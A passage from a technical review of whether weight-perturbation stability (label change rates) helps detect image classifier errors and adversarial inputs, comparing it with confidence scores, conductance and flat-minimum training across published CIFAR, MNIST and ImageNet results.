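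This supports the third premise, but only on average and only for changes to pixels. Mickisch and colleagues point out that the boundary seems to be close to most images in a few directions and much further away in the rest, so the shortest distance is a poor guide to the effect of a random change. The same problem applies to random noise on the weights, which rarely points in the direction that reduces the margin fastest.

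Distance to the true boundary is harder to measure, because nobody knows where it lies for photographs. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) instead used artificial drawings of curves, which a classifier sorted by whether the curve crossed itself. Each drawing has a compact numerical description, and the study estimated how far this description was from the nearest one with a different right answer. It found that 53% of misclassified drawings were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, a very small distance, compared with 6% of ordinary drawings. In many of these misclassified drawings the crossing was hard to see, so the mistakes were often on objectively difficult inputs, but the other 47% were further from the boundary.

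### Borderline inputs and doubtful labels

Many correct predictions are also close to the boundary. Suppose a classifier with 95% accuracy processes 10,000 images, and its wrong and correct predictions fall near the boundary at the rates found in the curve experiment. A rule that flags everything near the boundary would catch 265 of the 500 errors but also flag 570 correct predictions. Fewer than a third of the flagged predictions would be wrong, even though the rule is about nine times as likely to flag an error as it is to flag a correct prediction.

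Some of these false alarms are unavoidable, because some classes are hard to tell apart. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) trained networks on artificial two-class problems and varied how tightly the boundary had to fit between the classes. Tighter boundaries could make the loss more sensitive to weight changes even when the network classified every new example correctly. In those cases, the sensitivity reflects the difficulty of the task rather than errors.

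Wrong labels cause the opposite problem, because they make stable, sensible predictions count as errors. Suppose that 10 of a network's 100 recorded errors come from wrong labels and that their stability is typical of correct predictions. Even a score that ranked the other 90 errors perfectly would then have an AUROC of only about 0.95.

Some images are ambiguous, such as a blurred picture that half of annotators would call a cat and half a dog. A good network should be close to its decision boundary on such a picture, and a small perturbation of its weights may well change its answer. Whether that answer counts as correct depends on which annotator happened to label the picture, so no score can predict it. For these images, a stability score measures ambiguity, which may still be a good reason to pass the picture to a person.

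### Confident errors that every copy shares

The most serious objection is that some errors lie far from the decision boundary. Zhu and colleagues describe a confident error as one where the network's features place the image among images of the wrong class. They say the usual explanation is a spurious correlation, in which a feature accompanied a class in the training data without being part of it. For example, if nearly all the cows in the training photographs stood on grass, a network might classify a brown dog on a lawn as a cow.

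A perturbed copy inherits the association that the original network learned in training, and a small weight change is unlikely to remove an association that many weights encode together. The copies therefore agree on the cow for the same reason that the original network does, which makes them poor substitutes for independent predictions.

The confident error in the table has a margin of 4, which corresponds to 98% confidence if there are only two classes. There is a 98% chance that none of 500 copies changes its label. The length of its gradient would have to double from 100 to 200 to raise its flip probability to the typical prediction's 2.3%, and increase further for the error to stand out. A second signal would be most useful for confident errors, because they can't be detected from low confidence either.

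### Test prediction variance

Recent theory separates instability from error explicitly. Arpit (2025), in *TPV*, studied test prediction variance, the average squared change in a trained network's output f when its weights w change by a small random amount δ:

TPV = average over inputs x and changes δ of (f_{w+δ}(x) − f_w(x))²

For small changes this is approximately Tr(HC), where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix C describes the size and correlations of the noise, and H describes the average sensitivity of the output to the weights. If the noise is independent and equally strong on every weight, the expression becomes s² times the average of |g|², where g here is the gradient of the output. TPV therefore averages the same kind of quantity that could let stability add information beyond the margin. The formula also covers rounding if the rounding errors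 are assumed to be independent. Rounding to steps of size d then acts like noise with a standard deviation of d/√12.

When the noise averages to zero, the expected squared error of a perturbed copy is, to first order, the variance caused by the perturbation plus the squared error of the original network. Suppose the network's output is 3 and the copies' outputs vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected squared error is 0.01 + 9 if the true value is 0, and 0.01 + 0 if the true value is 3. The instability, measured by the variance, is 0.01 in both cases because the true value affects only the original network's error.

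Arpit proved that, if the noise is equally strong in all directions, TPV on the training data approaches TPV on test data as the network becomes very wide and both datasets become large. The result holds regardless of how well the network performs on new data. In 324 experiments on artificial data, the two values stayed close while TPV ranged over more than five orders of magnitude, even for networks only one neuron wide and networks that did much worse on test data than on training data. The two values no longer matched when there were only 10 training examples or, in another experiment, when the noise was too strong.

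These results count against the idea that |g| reveals errors, but not decisively. If larger errors came with much longer gradients, TPV should be clearly higher on the test data when a network does much worse there. But if gradients were twice as long for a tenth of the test inputs, the average of |g|² would rise by only 30%, which is within the 50% band that Arpit drew around equality. The artificial tasks also involved predicting numbers instead of classes. In a classifier, labels could flip more often on test images simply because the margins there are smaller.

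Comparisons between networks look more favourable. Arpit fine-tuned versions of an image network with different widths on slightly noisy targets for CIFAR-100, and the wider versions had lower TPV and lower test loss. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, networks that generalised better typically had lower TPV. A network's average sensitivity may therefore help predict its overall performance, but it does not identify the inputs the network gets wrong. Accordingly, the plain-language summary of *TPV* for the ICML 2026 conference proposes uses that concern whole networks, such as choosing between candidate models or deciding which parts of one to remove. TPV theory is about output sensitivity and contains no theorem that a stable prediction is correct or an unstable one wrong.

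### Rescaling the layers

Rescaling two layers by a factor of 10, as in the earlier example, changes the gradient g but not the predictions. The first layer's weights grow, so its part of g becomes ten times smaller, while the second layer's part becomes ten times larger. This can affect some inputs much more than others and so change their ranking, which is all that matters for detecting errors.

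Take two inputs with a margin of 2 and a gradient length of 100, and again let s be 0.01. For input A, the first layer contributes 99 to the gradient and the second 14.1. For input B, the contributions are the other way round. (They combine as the square root of the sum of squares, which is 100 for both.)

| | Length of g before | Flip probability before | Length of g after | Flip probability after |
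|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 100 | 2.3% | 141 | 8% |
| Input B | 100 | 2.3% | 990 | 42% |

Before the rescaling, the two predictions are equally stable, and afterwards, B is much less stable than A. The network still computes the same function, so the difference cannot be evidence that B is wrong.

Flatness measures have the same weakness. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) showed that reparameterizing a network can make a flat minimum sharp, or a sharp one flat, without changing the network's predictions. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* notes that even simply rescaling two layers changes all the common measures based on the curvature of the loss.

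How much this matters in practice depends on whether training produces such lopsided networks. In *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), researchers rescaled a network during training. Its sharpness jumped and then fell quickly as training continued, which suggests that ordinary training moves away from such states. In the same experiments, after a network had classified all its training examples correctly, further training kept lowering the loss and made the minimum look flatter, even though the function the researchers tracked stayed the same.

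Noise scaled to each layer's weights avoids this problem, as do the four mutation operators that Wang and colleagues used. For example, activation inverse turns a weight of 0.3 into −0.3 and a rescaled weight of 3 into −3, so the original and rescaled networks still make the same predictions as each other after mutation.

### Does training for weight stability make errors easier to detect?

The link between weight stability and errors can also be tested on whole networks. If the link is real, training a network to withstand weight changes might separate its correct predictions from its wrong ones, as Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) hypothesized in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*. A weight change makes a correct prediction wrong only if it closes the margin. In a flat minimum, weight changes make few correct predictions wrong, so the margins of correct predictions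 should be large.

This reasoning is incomplete because larger margins on correct predictions make errors easier to detect only if the margins on wrong predictions do not also grow. The researchers suggested that networks in flat minima rely less on spurious features, so their errors stay near the boundary, but they had no proof of this.

Their experiments compared standard training with two methods designed to find flat minima. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks at each training step for the small weight change that increases the loss most, calculates the gradient at the changed weights and uses it to update the original ones. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights that the network passes through in the later part of training. The researchers also combined the two. In every case they ranked the predictions by the highest class probability from one ordinary run, without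 perturbing the finished network. The extended study by Zhu and colleagues reports these AUROC values, averaged over three training runs:

| Network and data | Standard | SAM | SWA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 0.901 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 0.941 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.945 | 0.956 | 0.957 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | 0.849 | 0.861 | 0.867 | 0.874 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.886 | 0.897 | 0.899 |
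| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.862 | 0.874 | 0.877 | 0.878 |

The gains were smaller on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where the combination raised AUROC from 0.865 to 0.869 for one network and from 0.862 to 0.877 for another. The gains were larger on CIFAR-10 images corrupted by noise, blur, weather effects and other distortions. For ResNet110, AUROC rose from 0.799 to 0.852, averaged over 75 combinations of corruption type and strength.

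AUROC alone could mislead here because the comparison is between different networks, but accuracy does not seem to explain the improvement. With SWA, the accuracy of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.3% to 94.1%, while AUROC rose by almost 0.04. AUGRC calculated from these figures, where lower is better, is 0.0069 for standard training and 0.0052 for SWA. For the combined method, it is 0.0047.

As the hypothesis predicts, the combined method lowered the network's confidence on wrong predictions and largely preserved it on correct ones. It also prevented the decline in AUROC that Zhu and colleagues had noticed late in standard training, while accuracy was still rising. Part of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding this decline.

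Zhu and colleagues supported the results with a bound from statistical learning theory. The expected loss on new data is at most the sum of the training loss, the average increase in training loss when random noise perturbs the weights, and a term that shrinks as the training set grows. The second term is smaller at a flatter minimum. Like TPV, the bound is an average over inputs, so it cannot identify which predictions are wrong.

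It is uncertain whether flatness causes the improvement, because the experiments compared training methods rather than measured degrees of flatness. Mason-Williams and colleagues measured flatness for several image networks on the CIFAR collections and Tiny-ImageNet, with and without SAM, data augmentation and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Two of their three measures are designed to be unaffected by rescaling layers. Networks trained with these techniques often ended up in sharper minima than networks trained without them, but were more accurate, better calibrated and more robust to corrupted images. However, among networks trained without the techniques, flatter minima went with smaller gaps between training and test performance. SAM may therefore make errors easier to detect for reasons unrelated to the flatness of the final minimum.

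The improvement is useful for error detection whatever its cause. SAM calculates two gradients per training step instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training, but the finished network needs only one run per image. A stability score would still need extra runs, and it would be harder for it to improve on the confidence score, which is already better in a network trained with SAM.

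## Measurements on the ordinary mistakes of image classifiers

In 2018, alongside their tests on attacked images, Wang and colleagues measured how often perturbing a network changes its labels for ordinary misclassified images. They trained LeNet, a small network design from the 1990s, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For the CIFAR-10 photographs they used GoogLeNet, a much deeper network. For each operator and mutation rate, they ran the 500 perturbed copies on 171 digits and 951 photographs that the original networks had misclassified, which were nearly all the errors on the two test sets of 10,000 images each. For comparison, they also ran the copies on 1,000 correctly classified images from each set.

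With activation inverse, which reverses the signs of a neuron's weights, the average label change rates were:

| Network and data | Mutation rate | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.01 | 1.3% | 14.6% | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.03 | 3.1% | 27.2% | 24.1 | 8.9 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.05 | 3.9% | 32.5% | 28.6 | 8.4 |
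| GoogLeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 2.2% | 18.0% | 15.8 | 8.2 |
| GoogLeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 5.1% | 32.2% | 27.1 | 6.4 |
| GoogLeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.007 | 7.3% | 39.8% | 32.5 | 5.5 |

Wrong predictions changed label much more often than correct ones at every setting, and the other three operators gave the same result. The premise therefore holds on average for these two networks.

A higher mutation rate widens the difference between the two groups but shrinks their ratio. Low rates therefore look better by the ratio, which Wang and colleagues used, and high rates look better by the difference, which Wu, Michel and Briot used a year later. Neither measures how well LCR ranks individual predictions. On the photographs, for example, neuron switch had ratios of 15 and 11, higher than any for activation inverse, but the lowest AUROC of the four operators. A ratio can be large simply because correct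 predictions almost never change label, even if most wrong ones rarely change either.

The AUROC values for telling ordinary mistakes from correct predictions were:

| What changes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, activation inverse | 0.969 | 0.919 |
| Weights, Gaussian fuzzing | 0.973 | 0.915 |
| Weights, weight shuffling | 0.969 | 0.876 |
| Weights, neuron switch | 0.961 | 0.833 |
| Input, random changes | 0.970 | 0.915 |

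The last row comes from the group's earlier method of perturbing the inputs, which did about as well as the best weight operators. In that study, Wang and colleagues also ran a complete detector on misclassified training images. At its most sensitive setting, it caught 69% of the errors on digits and flagged 4% of correct predictions. On photographs, it caught 89% of the errors and flagged 2% of correct predictions.

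If two such different disturbances rank errors equally well, they probably both respond to the same property of the prediction. The obvious candidate is a small margin, since it makes the label easy to flip with either disturbance.

### ImageNet classes and the spread of label change rates

Wu and colleagues repeated the measurement in 2019 on three other networks. They trained ResNet20, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned two copies of the larger InceptionV3, which means they continued training an existing network on new data. They fine-tuned one copy on 50 randomly chosen classes of ImageNet photographs and the other on 100. They then used activation inverse to make 100 perturbed copies of each network, because AUROC on the 100-class network stopped improving at about 100 copies.

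On the 100-class network, correct predictions had an average LCR of 7.1% (standard deviation 14 points), and wrong predictions had an average of 41.5% (standard deviation 23 points). One standard deviation above the correct average is 21.1%, and one below the wrong average is 18.5%, so the two ranges overlap. The ranges overlapped for all six combinations of operator and mutation rate that Wu and colleagues tried.

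GoogLeNet's results were similar. Wang and colleagues published 99% confidence intervals for the averages, which imply standard deviations of about 14 points for correct predictions and 20 for wrong ones. At the highest mutation rate, the two ranges meet at around 20%. Only the digits show a clear gap, with the range for correct predictions ending at about 10% and the range for wrong ones starting at about 17%.

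So an average five or six times higher still leaves many individual predictions in the wrong order. The measured AUROC for the 100-class network was 0.901, and two bell curves with the same averages and spreads would give 0.90, although the actual distributions are not bell curves. For correct predictions, the standard deviation is twice the average, so most of them hardly ever change label, while a minority change often and produce the false alarms.

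### Conductance

Wu and colleagues compared LCR with a detector based on how the network arrives at its answer. The detector uses conductance, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan's measure of how much each part of a network contributes to the score of the predicted class. Here, each part is a feature map, the grid of outputs that one filter in a layer produces as it moves across the image.

The calculation starts from a reference image, such as an all-black one, and turns it into the real image in ten equal steps. At each step, it multiplies the change in a feature map's output by the rate at which the predicted class's raw score changes with that output. If the output rises by 0.5 and the score rises by 2 for each unit of output, the step contributes 1. Adding up the steps gives the feature map's conductance. The conductances of all the feature maps in a layer add up to approximately the difference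 in raw score between the real image and the reference.

The orange that InceptionV3 labelled "matchstick" with a probability of 0.991 shows why perturbing the weights might reveal errors. A genuine matchstick and the orange had fairly similar raw scores, 15.8 and 11.7, but the matchstick got most of its score from a few feature maps, while the orange's came in small amounts from many. One feature map contributed an average of 1.62 to the score when the network correctly recognised a matchstick, but only 0.25 when it mistook something else for one.

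To use these patterns, Wu and colleagues trained a second, small neural network to predict from the conductances in the last convolutional layer whether the classifier was wrong. For InceptionV3, that meant 2,048 numbers per image. They also trained a combined detector, which takes the conductance detector's output and the LCR as its two inputs. The AUROC values on the validation images, which the researchers had kept apart from the training and test images, were:

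| Network and data | Accuracy | LCR | Conductance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 82.9% | 0.887 | 0.927 | 0.933 |
| InceptionV3, 50 ImageNet classes | 98.1% | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.957 |
| InceptionV3, 100 ImageNet classes | 90.9% | 0.901 | 0.941 | 0.946 |

Conductance did better than LCR on all three. It also needed much less computation per image, with 11 runs of the network plus some backward passes, compared with 100 runs for LCR. But it had an advantage, because the second network learned to recognize errors from thousands of labelled examples. LCR is a single number that needs labels only for filtering the copies and choosing the settings and the threshold.

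Adding LCR to conductance raised AUROC by 0.006, 0.013 and 0.005. The largest gain, on 50 classes, is based on only about 47 errors, since the network classified 98.1% of the 2,500 validation images correctly. With so few errors, an AUROC of 0.931 has a standard error of about 0.026 by a common approximation. On the test images for the same 50 classes, which contained 175 errors, LCR caught 165 and conductance 155, with nearly the same number of false alarms. The combination caught 168 with fewer false alarms than either, so LCR did contribute something on this network.

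LCR may have contributed only information that confidence already provides. The conductances add up to the raw score of the winning class but give no direct information about the runner-up, so the conductance detector has no direct measure of the margin between them. LCR depends heavily on that margin. Wu and colleagues did not build a third detector combining conductance with the highest class probability, which would have shown whether LCR was still useful.

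### A worked example of false alarms

Wu and colleagues published the counts for the combined detector on the 5,000 test images of the 100-class network. The network misclassified 556 images, and the detector flagged 495 of them. It also flagged 630 of the 4,444 correct predictions, so 44% of its 1,125 flags were right.

They had set the threshold so that recall on the validation images was about the same for correct and wrong predictions. Other thresholds give different results:

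| Aim of the threshold | Errors caught (of 556) | False alarms (of 4,444) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal recall | 495 | 630 | 44% |
| Few false alarms | 310 | 120 | 72% |
| Few missed errors | about 553 | about 2,530 | 18% |

LCR alone, at its own equal-recall threshold, caught about 476 errors and raised about 835 false alarms, so 36% of its flags were right. Conductance alone caught about 498 errors and raised about 680 false alarms. Compared with conductance alone, the two measures together raised about 50 fewer false alarms and missed three more errors.

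Whether 44% is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged image. The system would accept 3,875 of the 5,000 predictions (77.5% coverage), and 61 of those would be wrong. The error rate would fall from 11.1% across all predictions to 1.6% among the accepted ones. If specialists then labelled every flagged image correctly, accuracy on all 5,000 would be 98.8%. (Wu and colleagues give 98.4% for this case, which is the accuracy on the accepted predictions alone.) The specialists would have to look at more than a fifth of the images, most of which the classifier had already labelled correctly.

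The share of correct flags also falls as the classifier improves. Suppose a better network made 100 errors on the 5,000 images and the detector still flagged the same fractions of misclassified and correctly classified images. It would catch 89 errors and raise about 695 false alarms, so 11% of its flags would be right.

### How the studies selected their copies

Wang and colleagues used the same test images to filter the copies by the 90% rule and to measure the label change rates. The filter therefore favours copies that happen to preserve the correct predictions on these images, which could make those predictions look more stable than correct predictions on new images.

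Wu and colleagues calculated AUROC on the validation images they had used to filter their copies, so their AUROC values have the same weakness. They also applied the finished detectors to separate test images, which gives a rough check. The average of LCR's recall on correct predictions and its recall on wrong ones rose from 0.81 on the validation images to 0.82 on the test images for CIFAR-10, and from 0.86 to 0.88 for the 50 classes. It stayed at 0.83 for the 100 classes. The lack of a drop makes sense, because the filter uses only one number per copy, its overall accuracy on thousands of images.

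Wu and colleagues took their ImageNet validation images from ImageNet's original training images, which the network they fine-tuned had probably already seen. That would explain why its accuracy on 50 classes was 98.1% on the validation images but 93.0% on the test images. Errors on familiar images may differ from errors on new ones, so the recall figures on the test images are better evidence than the AUROC values.

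Results may also depend on which copies are used. *MuFF* (2025) found that copies made by the same operator often disagreed with one another, and that how much they disagreed varied drastically with the operator and the network. Wu and colleagues found that 100 copies are enough, but they used one network and one set of copies, so the finding may not apply to other networks.

### The missing comparison with confidence

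Neither study compared LCR with the highest class probability, the one score that any system already has. Wang and colleagues compared it with random input changes, and Wu and colleagues with conductance. An AUROC of 0.92 sounds high, but later measurements of plain confidence on the same photographs give similar values:

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Error score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (Wang and colleagues) | 90.5% | LCR, 500 copies | 0.919 |
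| ResNet-18 (Gogulapati) | 92.9% | highest probability | 0.923 |
| ResNet20 (Wu and colleagues) | 82.9% | LCR, 100 copies | 0.887 |
| Four networks with a retrained last layer (Kalita and Singh) | 84–88% | highest probability | 0.883 |

Kalita and Singh also tested 14 publicly available networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The highest probability had an average AUROC of 0.920 on them, and the margin had 0.921. These comparisons are rough because the networks differ, but they show that confidence alone could explain the LCR results.

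Kalita and Singh came closer to a proper test, although they perturbed images instead of weights. They applied six mild changes to each image and combined two measurements: how often the label stayed the same and how much the highest probability changed. Across 201 evaluations, this consistency score was on average worse at detecting errors than the highest probability in every family of networks. It scored 0.904 against 0.920 on the 14 CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.855 against 0.891 on vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. Computing it took 8 to 15 times as long as an ordinary prediction.

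Counting label changes alone did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.781 on the 14 networks. This is partly because six perturbations allow only seven different scores, so many predictions tie. Using hundreds of perturbations would avoid most of those ties.

To compare predictions with similar margins, Kalita and Singh sorted the images of each run into ten groups by margin and checked within each group whether the raw scores of misclassified images moved further than those of correctly classified ones. The size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, and label stability with 0.535, both barely better than guessing. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, label stability barely distinguished errors from correct predictions, with an AUROC of 0.508, whereas the margin still had 0.773.

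The same grouping by margin would also test weight perturbation, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues reported results that way. Random input changes and weight changes detected errors about equally well in 2018, so the result for input changes is a reason to expect little from weight changes. This evidence is not conclusive, because the two kinds of change can affect the same image differently.

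Kalita and Singh did find one benefit on altered photographs. When random noise covered the images, the networks became badly overconfident and the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Most of this gain came from blurring, which partly removes the noise. If a label changes after blurring, it probably depended on the noise. Perturbing the weights leaves the noise in the image, so this explanation gives no reason to expect the same gain from weight perturbation.

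Stable errors also appeared on a medical task. A ResNet-18 with a retrained last layer sorted retinal scans into four classes with only 62.9% accuracy, yet its labels stayed the same under 91% of the image changes (one of the six, a slight rotation, left these small scans unaltered). It recognised only 12% of the scans showing drusen, deposits under the retina, and its wrong answers on those scans were as stable as any others. Drusen made up 8% of the training scans and a quarter of the test scans. The network had learned to predict drusen rarely, and mild changes to an image do not remove that bias.

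### Larger vision models

No one appears to have retested LCR on the ordinary mistakes of modern vision models. The figures above come from five 2018 and 2019 networks, the largest of which distinguished 100 classes. Recent error-detection studies use vision transformers, networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and models that connect images with text, but they test other signals.

The nearest experiment with weights is in *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026), which tested how well a score could tell ImageNet photographs from unfamiliar images. Quint made 20 copies of a vision transformer with 86.6 million weights, randomly changed weights in the last block of each copy, and used the entropy of their averaged class probabilities as the score. This score did slightly worse than the original network's confidence, with an AUROC of 0.725 against 0.735 for unfamiliar images that resemble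 ImageNet and 0.844 against 0.860 for more distant ones. Refitting the layer after the changed weights to preserve the network's behaviour on familiar images raised the AUROC to 0.765 and 0.879.

Detecting unfamiliar images is a different task from detecting ordinary mistakes, and a method can be good at only one of them. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) tested the Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This method draws perturbed weights from a distribution fitted around the trained ones. It was competitive at detecting unfamiliar images, but it lowered accuracy and scored close to zero on the study's measure of confidence estimation.

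A simple confidence score is still hard to beat on newer models. *ViLU* (2025) used 13 image collections to examine the errors of CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. A simple confidence score did better than two more complex methods designed for ordinary classifiers, although detectors that learned from data did better still. When Shin and Kim added their second signal to two fine-tuned versions of the same vision transformer, AUROC rose by 0.42 percentage points on the version with the weaker confidence score but by only 0.08 on the other. If LCR behaves similarly, it would improve error detection least on the best networks.

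Noise on a network's activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next, has had more recent attention than noise on its weights. In *APEX*, Ren and colleagues measured escape noise, the level of activation noise that changes the network's original answer, on networks for CIFAR, traffic signs and ImageNet. They used 1,000 runs per image, or 100 for ImageNet. A typical picture of a horse kept its label at a noise level that had already changed the label of an unusual one to bird or aeroplane.

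On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, escape noise correlated strongly with two established measures of how typical an image is. The memorisation score measures how much more often networks classify an image correctly when they have trained on it than when they have not. The consistency score measures how reliably networks classify an image they have not trained on. Images with high memorisation scores escaped at much lower noise. Networks tend to get these images wrong unless they have trained on them, so the result links instability to difficulty. These correlations do not measure how well escape noise detects a particular network's own mistakes, and Ren and colleagues report no AUROC for that.

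They argue that escape noise captures more than confidence because, during training, the average confidence on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images kept rising while the average escape noise hardly changed. But averages cannot show whether the two scores rank images differently. If training doubled the last layer's weights and biases, all the raw scores would double and confidence would rise. Each image's escape noise would stay the same, because the noise passing through that layer would also double, and so would the order of the images by margin. Showing that escape noise adds information about errors would require comparing the two rankings on the same network.

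Ren and colleagues also removed all the images of one CIFAR-10 class and gave its label to a random half of another class's images, so that nothing in the training data favored either label for that kind of image. As activation noise increased, the trained network's predictions moved steadily from one label to the other, whereas noise on the weights or the input caused no consistent shift. However, the weight noise had the same strength in every layer. Noise scaled to each layer, or the mutation operators with their accuracy filter, might have given a different result.

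## Inputs altered by an attacker

The boundary argument is stronger for adversarial inputs than for ordinary mistakes, because an attack that seeks the smallest change can stop once the label changes. *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attack that gradually lowers the probability of the right class and stops when it reaches 0.49 and another class has 0.51.

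Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, put the same point formally. Let C(x) be the class that the network predicts for an image x, and let δ be the smallest change that alters it. Undoing even a tiny share μ of the change then restores the original class:

C(x + δ) ≠ C(x), but C(x + (1 − μ)δ) = C(x)

The margin m of such an image is almost zero, so the flip probability from the boundary argument, Φ(−m / (s|g|)), is close to Φ(0), or one half. If only two classes compete, small random weight changes should change the label in about half the copies.

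### Five attacks and where they stop

Wang and colleagues tested their detector on five attacks:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by the same fixed amount in a single step, in the direction that increases the network's loss.
- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, changes a few pixels at a time, choosing those that most favour a class the attacker has picked.
- C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, solves an optimisation problem that balances a small total change against a high score for the wrong class.
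- DeepFool, which Mickisch and colleagues used to measure distances, repeatedly moves the image towards the nearest estimated boundary.
- The black-box attack needs only the network's outputs, which it uses to train a substitute network, and then applies FGSM to the substitute.

FGSM takes a step of fixed size regardless of the distance to the decision boundary, so it can overshoot. The black-box attack crosses the substitute network's boundary, which may not match the real network's.

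Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, estimated the smallest pixel change that would alter the label again, using the first 100 test images of each collection:

| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.56 | 0.385 |
| FGSM | 0.109 | 0.274 |
| JSMA | 0.055 | 0.013 |
| C&W | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

The C&W images lay almost exactly on the boundary. On CIFAR-10, the FGSM images were nearly as far from it as unaltered photographs, partly because the CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate and even unaltered photographs were close to its boundary.

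### How often attacked images change label

Wang and colleagues measured label change rates for up to 1,000 images per attack, with the same 500 copies that they used for ordinary mistakes. These are the averages for activation inverse, at a mutation rate of 0.05 on MNIST and 0.005 on CIFAR-10:

| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary mistakes | 32.5% | 32.2% |
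| FGSM | 54.5% | 27.9% |
| JSMA | 59.1% | 47.8% |
| C&W | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| DeepFool | 50.3% | 47.7% |
| Black-box | 54.0% | 21.7% |

When the weights were perturbed, images from all five attacks changed label far more often than correct predictions did. On digits, images from four of the attacks also changed label more often than ordinary mistakes did. On photographs, only JSMA and DeepFool images changed label clearly more often than ordinary mistakes, while FGSM and black-box images did so less often.

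Distance from the boundary explains the results for photographs fairly well, since the two attacks that do not search for the nearest boundary produced the most stable images. It does not explain the C&W results, because images on the boundary should change label in about half the copies, and the C&W images did so in only 28% and 34%. Wang and colleagues' C&W images may have lain further across the boundary than Zhao's, or the mutation operators may have systematically shifted the margins in one direction.

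The high FGSM figure on digits is also doubtful. With neuron switch at the lowest mutation rate, correct predictions changed label in 0.12% of the mutated copies and FGSM images in 44.7%. The published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 48 points across the FGSM images, close to the largest possible for that average. Nearly half of the images must therefore have changed label in almost every copy, and most of the others in almost none. It is odd that such small mutations would change the same labels every time, since an image near the decision boundary should change label in some copies and not in others. One possible explanation is that the recorded labels for these images never matched the original network's predictions, in which case the average overstates their instability.

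### Do the results carry over to ordinary mistakes?

A high detection rate on attacked images is weak evidence about ordinary mistakes, because an attack that stops at the boundary selects for instability.

Zhang and colleagues show that a network's confidence in its errors depends on how the errors are produced. Besides attacks, they used two testing tools that alter images at random and can move an image well past the decision boundary in one step. On a CIFAR-10 network, the gap between the two highest class probabilities averaged 0.945 for correct predictions, 0.39 to 0.57 for errors found with the testing tools, and at most 0.10 for attacked images. A detector that catches near-ties may therefore miss many of the more confident errors.

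How well a detector catches attacked inputs does not show how well it catches ordinary mistakes, or the reverse. At its most sensitive setting, Wang and colleagues' earlier detector caught 79% to 97% of attacked digits and 69% of ordinary mistakes on digits. On photographs, it caught 57% to 77% of attacked images and 89% of ordinary mistakes.

### AUROC and the confidence baseline

LCR distinguished attacked images from correctly classified unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.909 to 0.998 on digits and 0.707 to 0.979 on photographs, depending on the attack and the operator. Wang and colleagues compared LCR with two baselines, their own earlier method of changing the input and a method by Feinman and colleagues that combines estimates of how typical an image is and how uncertain the network is.

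| Attack and data | LCR, activation inverse | Input changes | Typicality and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, MNIST | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.906 |
| JSMA, MNIST | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.981 |
| C&W, MNIST | 0.958 | 0.939 | 0.979 |
| Black-box, MNIST | 0.979 | 0.940 | – |
| DeepFool, MNIST | 0.988 | – | – |
| FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 0.896 | 0.910 | 0.722 |
| JSMA, CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.875 | 0.915 |
| C&W, CIFAR-10 | 0.926 | 0.839 | 0.922 |
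| Black-box, CIFAR-10 | 0.874 | 0.925 | – |
| DeepFool, CIFAR-10 | 0.974 | – | – |

In four of the eight cases with a comparison, a baseline beat even the best of the four operators. On photographs, LCR lost only on the two attacks that left images relatively stable. The black-box result on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence, because the substitute network was less than 50% accurate and Wang and colleagues reported no detection accuracy for that attack.

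As with ordinary mistakes, the study did not compare LCR with plain confidence. Zhang and colleagues came close to doing so. They made copies of the network by randomly switching off neurons, ran each image through 50 or 100 copies, and counted how often the label differed from the original, which is LCR with a different kind of perturbation. Their confidence score was the gap between the two highest probabilities in one run with no neurons switched off.

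The confidence score outperformed label changes in all 16 combinations of four networks and four attacks. On a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.992 to 1.000, against 0.973 to 0.983 for label changes. On an ImageNet network, both scores did worst on DeepFool images, with an AUROC of 0.794 for confidence and 0.775 for label changes. For the other three attacks, the AUROC was 0.968 to 1.000 for confidence and 0.845 to 0.879 for label changes.

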